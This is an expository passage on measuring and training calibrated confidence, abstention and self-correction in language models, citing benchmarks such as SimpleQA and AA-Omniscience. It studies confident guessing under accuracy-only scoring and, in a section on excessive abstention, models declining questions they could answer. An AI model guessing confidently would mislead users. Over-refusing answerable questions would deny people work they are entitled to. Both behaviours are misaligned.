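Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confident guess therefore earns as much on average as a hesitant one, so the reward does not encourage the model to report doubt.

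Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from the reward. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), uses

reward = z − (c − z)²

with z and c as in the Brier score. A right answer with 95 percent confidence earns 0.9975. A wrong answer loses 0.36 at 60 percent confidence and about 0.90 at 95 percent.

Under this reward, a model cannot gain by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, even though doing so incurs no penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p², so a likelier answer always has a higher expected reward. With a logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, a deliberate error can be the better choice, because an honest 50 percent guess would have an expected reward of about −0.19, compared with 0 for the error.

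The method works only if the model tries different confidence levels, and Wang and colleagues found that models rarely do. After RLCR training on maths, a model's accuracy was 39 percent lower on a hard test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10 percent lower. Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of training on examples before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 70 percent of the answers to a question are right, the target is 85 percent for a right answer and 35 percent for a wrong one. The training examples include the same number of answers for each target, and the model learns reasoning only from the right answers.

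The table compares the results of the two papers. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA and tested it on six other question sets. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths and also tested it on eight sets of general questions.

| Training | ECE, same subject | AUROC, same subject | ECE, new subjects | AUROC, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
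| Ordinary reward (Damani) | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR (Damani) | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary reward (Wang) | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR (Wang) | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR (Wang) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The gains only partly carry over to new subjects. Even with CalibSFT, the calibration error on general questions is about twice as large as on maths. Wang and colleagues also tried CalibSFT with four other forms of reinforcement learning, and ECE on the general questions was between 0.17 and 0.19 each time. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered the AUROC on those questions from 0.66 to 0.61, so training on examples alone did not make the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones on new subjects. Accuracy barely fell in either paper.

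*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents CREDO, a method that calculates confidence from the probabilities of two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of having the model write a number. Confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the sum of the two probabilities, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. Because this is a smooth function of the model's parameters, training can correct it directly, without the model first having to generate a better number. The system can show the user this value as a percentage, but it needs access to token probabilities to calculate it.

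CREDO's finer scale makes it easier to choose how many answers to send to a person. On maths it offered 372 possible cut-off points, compared with 15 for RLCR. Among the half of maths answers with the highest confidence, 98.6 percent were right with CREDO and 95.2 percent with RLCR. CREDO also transferred better. After training on code, its ECE on maths was 0.117, compared with 0.170 for RLCR and 0.335 for a model trained with the ordinary reward. In the opposite direction, RLCR's ECE on code rose from 0.075 when trained on code to 0.228 when trained on maths.

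Park and colleagues train models to say whether they know an answer. They make many copies of a model with small random changes to its parameters, test each copy, and move the original towards the changes that scored best. A copy gets 2 points if it says it knows the answer and is right, 0 if it says it knows and is wrong, and 1 if it says it doesn't know, whether or not its answer is right. Training on trivia raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's type 2 d′ from 0.29 to 1.02, above all three commercial models in the earlier table, although its trivia accuracy was only 51 percent.

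They also taught a smaller model a set of invented facts, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. On questions about the invented facts, its d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The model had never practised judging its knowledge of those facts, so the skill had partly transferred to new material.

Such training may strengthen a signal that models already have. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after training, its model was uncertain rather than confident when it was wrong, and attributes this to a weak signal in the original model that training made clearer.

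### Confidence that matches the model's own uncertainty

So far, the test of a confidence figure has been factual calibration, which is how well the figure matches the model's accuracy. Faithful calibration is how well it matches the model's internal uncertainty, which researchers usually estimate from how consistent the model's answers are when a question is repeated.

A system's stated confidence can be faithful to its own uncertainty without being factually calibrated, and vice versa. Suppose the refund agent approves a request in five of ten runs and declines it in the other five. If it says it is 95 percent sure of approving, it misrepresents its own uncertainty, even if approval is right. An agent that repeats the same misconception in all ten runs and says it is certain is faithful but wrong. Agent A, which always states 70 percent confidence, is factually calibrated, but it isn't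 faithful if some of its decisions are the same in every run and others vary.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train models to express their uncertainty faithfully. The model writes a confidence score after each sentence, and the main reward depends on how closely these scores match the consistency of the model's sampled answers. Smaller rewards preserve accuracy, factual calibration and the output format.

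The new idea in reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF) is to have the model predict what share of its scores are faithful, and to compare this prediction with the actual share. If an answer has above-average faithfulness, its faithfulness counts for more in training the more accurate the prediction is. The extra weight is 1 − (predicted share − actual share)². If the model predicts 90 percent and the actual share is 50 percent, the answer's faithfulness counts 1.84 times as much as usual, compared with 2 times for a perfect prediction.

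A separate language model can then turn the scores into phrases such as "it is likely that". Human judges preferred its output to that of an earlier method in at least 95 percent of comparisons, whether they were judging variety, naturalness, helpfulness or fit with the context.

The team trained on 2,000 factual questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets that included maths and science. Their faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1.

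| System | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same training without the extra weight | 0.77 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RLMF | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B, same training without the extra weight | 0.51 | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B, RLMF | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% |

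GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were prompted to express their uncertainty in words and had no training for this task. The two small models still scored 0.82 and 0.83 after the rewriting step, so the difference in format doesn't explain their lead. The skill also transferred well, with average scores of 0.80 or 0.81 across the same ten datasets after training on maths word problems, on spotting false statements or on recognising unanswerable questions.

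This result is more encouraging than the one for factual calibration, possibly because a faithful model only has to report how settled its answer is, and needn't recognise when a settled answer on an unfamiliar subject is wrong. In their survey, Liu, Gani and colleagues describe the evidence on transfer as conflicting, since models in another study had to train on several tasks before their confidence improved on new ones. The main results for RLCR, CalibSFT, CREDO and RLMF come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the gains may differ for leading commercial models.

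The shop could not rely on faithfulness alone to choose which refunds to check. After RLMF, the Brier score of Llama's internal confidence was 0.26. Llama's accuracy was 41 percent, so a constant confidence of 41 percent would have scored better, at 0.24. Llama's faithful reports were therefore a poor guide to whether its answers were right. Qwen's score was 0.19, better than the 0.25 for a constant confidence, so its reports were both faithful and informative about its mistakes.

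## Testing whether a system declines to answer when it does not know

A confidence figure is of little use if the system answers even when the figure is low. Suppose a customer asks the refund agent whether the courier left a parcel with a neighbour. The agent can't see the courier's records, so it should reply that it doesn't know. Researchers call this abstention. Most benchmarks can't measure it, because they score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

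### Why guessing pays

On a typical benchmark, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. An answer with a 20 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while declining earns 0. Guessing scores higher on average than declining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact, persist partly because benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose training data and methods partly by benchmark scores, so they favour models that guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks the team reviewed, nine gave no such credit. The other, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might score lower than an answer rated fair despite factual errors. *The Missing "I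 Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of HellaSwag and three other widely used tests.

The falsehoods originate in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, because some facts follow no pattern it could learn. If an obscure person's birthday never appears in the training data, the model has no way to pick it out from the 364 other dates, but it has learned that a date usually follows "was born on". Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a model's hallucination rate after this stage will be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. For example, if 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but the usual scoring discourages that.

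Their remedy is to set a confidence target, t, and print it in the question along with the scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the target. The table shows the effect on an answer that is 60 percent likely to be right.

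| Target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of the answer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

The 2025 paper gives the cost at t = 0.75 as 2 points, but this is a slip, since 0.75/0.25 is 3.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and the American SAT once did it. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would. They want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this rule, because the leaderboards that developers care about rarely include special tests for hallucination.

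### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, distinguishes declining to answer from answering wrongly. It has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), human trainers wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time. The team kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. A second trainer then answered it independently, and the team dropped it if the two trainers' answers disagreed. A third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, and the mismatches suggested that about 3 percent of the set was faulty.

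Every question in SimpleQA has an answer, so the benchmark tests whether a model can tell which answers it doesn't know. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table gives results for three models from 2024, in percent. The last column is a score calculated from the other columns, which deducts one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
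|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 |

The F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares, correct answers out of all questions and correct answers out of those attempted, which equals 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions). An extra guess with probability p of being correct adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so guessing raises the score on average whenever p is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o would gain by guessing whenever it was more than about 19 percent sure. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this kind of loophole and suggest closing it with a fixed penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores well above GPT-4o.

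Accuracy alone is a poor test of whether a system declines to answer when it does not know, because it counts a declined question the same as a wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

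Google researchers later cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). They found that 119 of the original questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, resolved conflicts between sources and dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content. At several stages they also favoured questions that leading models got wrong, so a score on this set understates how much a model knows in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score at release, 55.6.

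Haas and colleagues also had the automatic grader grade each reply ten times to find replies that it graded inconsistently. Some of the grades differed on whether the model had answered at all. When asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, one model replied that the show gives no exact number but that he had been there a very long time. The answer key gives seven years. The reply could be a wrong answer or a polite way of declining, so any score that treats the two differently depends on how the grader classifies it.

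### Tests of the penalty rule, and objections to it

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the penalty makes it worthwhile to reduce hallucinations. They used a simple method to reduce them, in which a model answers twice and declines if its two answers disagree. The table shows average SimpleQA scores without and with this check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
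|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score under ordinary accuracy, which gives developers a reason not to use it. When the rule is stated, the check raises every score. The results in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because with no penalty the models had to answer every time. The check then became a different procedure that picks the better of two answers.

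Most of the incentive comes from the penalty, whether or not the question mentions it. When the team deducted a point per error without telling the models, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty also lets a model adjust without the check. Telling GPT-5 about it raised the model's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

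Other researchers found that models barely adjusted to the penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer on school maths, medical exam and graduate science questions. The models typically declined less than 1 percent of the time and still got more than 10 percent wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent sure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports the same pattern, even when the prompt told models to use their own stated confidence to decide whether to answer. The type of question may explain why the models in the *Nature* paper adjusted more. A model that can't recall an obscure fact may have a clearer sign that it could be wrong than one that has reasoned its way to a wrong answer.

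Models' internal probabilities help separate right answers from wrong ones, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that they also predict when GPT-4o declines. Without any instruction about a threshold, GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was about 77 percent. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) is therefore too strong in claiming that no scoring rule can fix hallucination because a language model cannot detect that its answer lacks a basis in fact. It argues that the model would just learn to produce "I don't know" in contexts that resemble those where its training data did so. The objection does hold for misconceptions, where a model is confident and wrong, because a penalty can't help when the model's confidence gives no sign of the error.

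Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A shop could write a confidence target into the refund agent's instructions, but a customer typing a question won't. So a model that declines appropriately when given a target may still guess in ordinary conversation.

### Training models to decline

If instructions have little effect, developers can put the penalty into training. Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models by reinforcement learning, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. They began with puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth.

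With no penalty, the model got about 15 percent of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined. With penalties of 1 to 5 points, wrong answers fell below 2 percent, and the model declined 5 to 10 percent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20 points, it declined every puzzle.

On competition maths, the trade-off was milder. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 6.25 percent and lowered right answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75 percent, but the model declined to answer about a third of the problems. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduce errors without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

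It is less clear that one model can serve every level of risk, as Kalai and colleagues hope. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to read the penalty from the prompt, but it responded only weakly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt in which the hallucination rate stayed much the same whatever the target. Its researchers thought the wide range of targets in training had made it hard for the model to learn a consistent strategy. For now, a shop that wants a cautious agent may do better with a model trained to be cautious than with one prompted to be.

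### Questions that nobody could answer

SimpleQA's questions are hard, but a person could answer them by looking them up. Customers also ask questions that can't be answered as worded, such as "Can I get my money back?" when they haven't said which order they mean.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. These include questions whose answers nobody knows, and questions that leave out details, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or need more recent information than the model has. A model abstains if it declines to give a definite answer, so asking for a missing detail counts. Another language model judges each response, and the main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained.

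None of the 20 models tested handled these questions well, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24 percent on average, even in maths and science, the main subjects of such training. The usual reward for reasoning models could explain this, because it gives no credit for recognising that a problem has no solution. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that reasoning models do detect internally that a problem is unsolvable, but their answers often don't acknowledge it. If that is right, the problem is more in how the models decide whether to answer than in how they monitor themselves.

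In medicine, a confident answer to an unanswerable question can do harm. In a survey of metacognition, Liu and colleagues list three situations in which a clinical system may need to say "I don't know" and pass the case to a clinician: conflicting evidence, missing patient information, and a question outside the system's scope.

Griot and colleagues published a test for this, MetaMedQA, in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They took multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and added the options "none of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". They removed the right answer from some questions, so that "none of the above" became correct. Other questions referred to an image or other material that was missing. A third group were about the Glianorex, a fictional organ, so no model could have learned the answers.

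Griot and colleagues reported models' overall accuracy, how often they noticed that the right option was missing, and how often they recognised a question they could not answer. The researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer. All 12 models often failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge, and gave confident answers even when the right option was absent. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is more useful for designing such a test than for predicting how current models would do on it.

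### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs the best-known current test of when models decline to answer. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and science (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out any that were too easy or ambiguous. To answer one of them, a model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

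Models answer without a search engine or other tools. The prompt instructs them to make clear when they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer, but it doesn't state a penalty. A Google model then gives each reply one of four grades. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply stating that the model isn't certain of the value counts as not attempted.

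Artificial Analysis reports three main figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so it amounts to a penalty of 1 point. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

In other words, it is how often a model answered wrongly, instead of declining or answering partially, on the questions it did not get right. Artificial Analysis treats these wrong answers as guesses, although some must be misconceptions that the model had no reason to doubt.

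When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, which is what a model would get by declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39 percent each, but their hallucination rates were 81 and 64 percent. Larger models were more accurate but not consistently better at declining questions they could not answer correctly.

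Scores have risen a great deal since. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. In separate posts that autumn, the company reported hallucination rates of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at their maximum effort settings.

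A hallucination rate of 59 percent means that a model gives wrong answers to 59 percent of the questions it does not get right, not that 59 percent of its answers are false. Suppose one system gets 90 of 100 questions right and has a rate of 59 percent. It gives wrong answers to about 6 of the remaining 10. A second system gets 30 right and has a rate of 11 percent, so it gives wrong answers to about 8 of the remaining 70. The second system makes more errors despite its much lower rate. Its users also have more reason to doubt any answer they get, because about one in five of its answers is wrong, compared with about one in sixteen for the first system.

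The real leaders differ less in how much they know, so the hallucination rate matters more for them. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48. Combining each model's net score with its hallucination rate gives its approximate results per 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 45 |
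| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 13 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives about seven more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and 13 more wrong ones. It is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point, for instance when a user can check each answer in seconds. Otherwise Gemini 4 Carbon is better. A buyer could not work this out from accuracy, hallucination rate or net score alone.

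Contamination doesn't seem to have affected the results much. The company has published a tenth of the original questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the average difference between net scores on the public and private questions was only 0.2 points. A GPT-5 system wrote the questions, so their wording could still favor models from the same family.

### Declining too often

Excessive abstention means declining questions that the system could have answered. A refund agent that passes every request to a person will never send £400 by mistake, but it is no use to the shop. Models differ greatly in how readily they decline. On its page *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI reports that in its own runs of the benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 percent of the 1,000 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 percent.

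Epoch AI wanted to compare how much models knew, but models that often declined to answer scored lower than their knowledge warranted. In August 2026 Epoch began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15 percent to under 1 percent. The new instruction is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with the confidence target set to zero. It makes accuracy a fairer measure of knowledge, but the scores no longer show whether a model declines when it should.

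A system that declines often may be right to do so. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63 percent of the questions in SimpleQA. When instructed to guess, it raised its accuracy from 16.0 to 21.8 percent, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8 to 76.7 percent. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9 percent of the additional answers were right. Declining was therefore the right choice for nearly all of those questions, unless wrong answers do almost no harm.

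A good way to measure excessive abstention is to run a benchmark while allowing the model to decline questions, then make it guess on the ones it declined. If it gets 80 percent of those right, it is far too cautious for most uses. Evaluators can report the shares of right, wrong and declined answers from the first run, along with the model's accuracy on the declined questions from the second. Readers can then apply whatever penalty suits their use.

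Unanswerable questions need a different check, because evaluators learn nothing from forcing a guess when no answer is right. They can instead mix in similar questions that do have answers. Suppose 20 of the 100 refund messages leave out the order number, and the agent asks for more information on 18 of them, but also on 24 of the 80 complete messages. It caught 90 percent of the unanswerable requests but needlessly delayed 30 percent of the answerable ones.

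## Testing whether a system finds errors in its own work

An agent that declines doubtful requests will still make mistakes on some of those it accepts. If the refund agent types £400 instead of £40, it can still prevent the loss, but it has to recognise that something is wrong, find the mistake and correct it in time. Evaluators test these three abilities separately, because a model can have one without the others.

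### Detecting, locating and correcting a mistake

To test detection, evaluators show an agent its own finished decisions and ask whether each one is right. They need to include right decisions as well as wrong ones, because an agent that flags every decision would catch all its errors without telling right from wrong. Suppose the agent got 80 of 100 refunds right. If it flags 15 of the 20 wrong decisions and 8 of the 80 right ones, it catches 75 percent of its errors and has a false-alarm rate of 10 percent.

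To test whether a model can locate an error, people first mark the step where each piece of work goes wrong, and the model then has to name that step. They should mark the earliest wrong step, since later steps often repeat the error. For example, if the model types £400 by mistake and then promises £400 in a confirmation email, they should mark the step where it typed the amount. Some of the work should contain no error, so that a model can't score well just by naming a likely step each time.

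To test whether a model can correct its own work, evaluators ask it to revise all its answers, then count how many change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. They should also have the model solve the same problems again from scratch, because a second attempt fixes some errors by luck, and only improvement beyond that comes from checking.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested error detection and correction separately on three older models, each of which had attempted 500 school maths problems. The percentages are shares of each model's wrong answers.

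| Model | Wrong answers | Detected | Corrected unaided | Corrected after guessing the location | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected almost three times as many errors as it detected, presumably by solving the problems again without detecting the original errors. GPT-3.5's 82 percent detection rate is hard to interpret because Li tested detection only on wrong answers, so a model that labels most solutions incorrect would get a similar score.

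Li's data give only limited support to the paper's broader conclusions. Li argues that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves, but DeepSeek's rate is based on 5 corrections out of 30, with a margin of error from 6 to 35 percent. Li also concludes that hints about where the error is hurt every model, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 with hints. The models wrote the hints themselves, and Li didn't score the hints' accuracy, so the other two models' rates may have fallen only because their hints pointed to the wrong step.

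A model can also notice a mistake and continue with the same plan. zxsimon describes a simple farming game in which Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then decided it had to finish what it had started.

### Revising an answer without help

In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues found that language models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems when they had to correct themselves without help. Other researchers had reported better results, but some had used the answer key to ask for revisions only when an answer was wrong, so the model didn't have to detect the error itself.

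*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models under stricter conditions. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and revised it, without tools, feedback or the answer key. The table shows some of the results as percentages of all questions.

| Model and task | Right at first | Right after revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
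|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical conditions | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert questions | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard reasoning | 84.0 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert questions | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

The reasoning and expert questions in the table are multiple choice. On the expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points overall, but it changed about three-quarters of its correct answers. That looks more like guessing again than finding errors.

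Revision worked much better on the logical conditions task, where a model has to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that every condition in a long list holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. Revision also helped more where answers were easier to check in another benchmark, which covers about 23 kinds of reasoning problem.

 

The refund agent's £400 error is easy to check, because the agent can compare the amount with the price on the order. The agent would gain less from rechecking whether a customer is telling the truth. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with repeated fresh attempts, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. Gemini 3 Pro's gains on the reasoning problems were small, perhaps because it already corrects many errors while working out its first answer.

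### The same error as the model's own or as someone else's

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may not know better, or it may know better and fail to apply the knowledge. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by presenting each error in two ways. In one version, the user's message contains the error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, Tsui placed the same words at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had written them, and let it continue. The measure is

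blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time when the error is in the user's message, but only 28 percent when it is in the model's own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65 percent. The average for 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5 percent. These models often failed to correct errors in their own text that they could correct in a user's message.

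Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. On school maths problems, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 92 percent of the time after its own error and 89 percent after the user's. But the 8-billion-parameter version had a blind spot of 49 percent on the easiest questions.

Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", are rare in ordinary training conversations but common in those written by reasoning models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot of the ordinary models by 89 percent on average. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy with thinking mode off from 12 to 87 percent, slightly above the 84 percent the model reached with thinking on. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these scores don't show how often adding "Wait" would make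 a model abandon a right answer.

Tsui planted most of the errors, so the 64.5 percent figure doesn't estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. A separate test used mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes were presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. For the rest, the models may not have known the right answer.

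*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) reports a similar effect when models rated whether their own code was correct. The ratings separated working code from faulty code with an AUROC of 0.99 when the code appeared in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated it in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one reply. A shop that wants its agent to review refunds should therefore have it do so in a new conversation.

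Reasoning models also seem to question their work earlier. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow a visible problem, such as a contradiction, from those in which a model questions a step before any problem is visible. The second kind was rare in ordinary models but appeared consistently in four reasoning models. The count includes only solutions that ended in a right answer, so it leaves out cases where questioning a step led to a wrong one.

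### Checks from outside the model

Running code changes the task because a test can detect errors for the model. If a model writes a program that calculates refunds, and a test shows that the result is 400 instead of 40, the model only has to find the cause and correct it. Stav and colleagues therefore separate unaided revision from revision with tools, search results, people or other models. Improvement with such help doesn't necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

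A user may still need outside help to catch a system's errors. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) links the 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues to continued interest in outside critics and in systems that combine detection with revision. A payment tool that rejects any refund above the purchase price will stop the £400 payment even if the agent fails to detect the error. But it will allow a £40 refund to the wrong customer, because an outside check catches only the errors it was built to catch.

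Deciding when to use a check is part of self-monitoring. zxsimon has noticed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often makes a confident claim, then decides to look for evidence with its tools. Evaluators could record how often an agent runs an available check before it acts, and whether it does so more often when its first decision is wrong.

### Self-knowledge or knowledge of hard questions

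When a model correctly doubts an answer, the doubt may come from its internal state, for instance because it failed to recall a fact. Or the model may have learned that questions about obscure award winners are hard, which another system could learn too. Researchers try to separate these explanations by comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it:

1. Record how model A behaves on many questions.
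2. Train A on part of this record to predict its own behaviour.
3. Train model B on the same part to predict A's behaviour.
4. Test both on new questions.

If model A predicts its own behaviour better than model B predicts it, A may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced this test in 2024 and found such an advantage, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The same work describes a contrary result by Song and colleagues, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models assigned.

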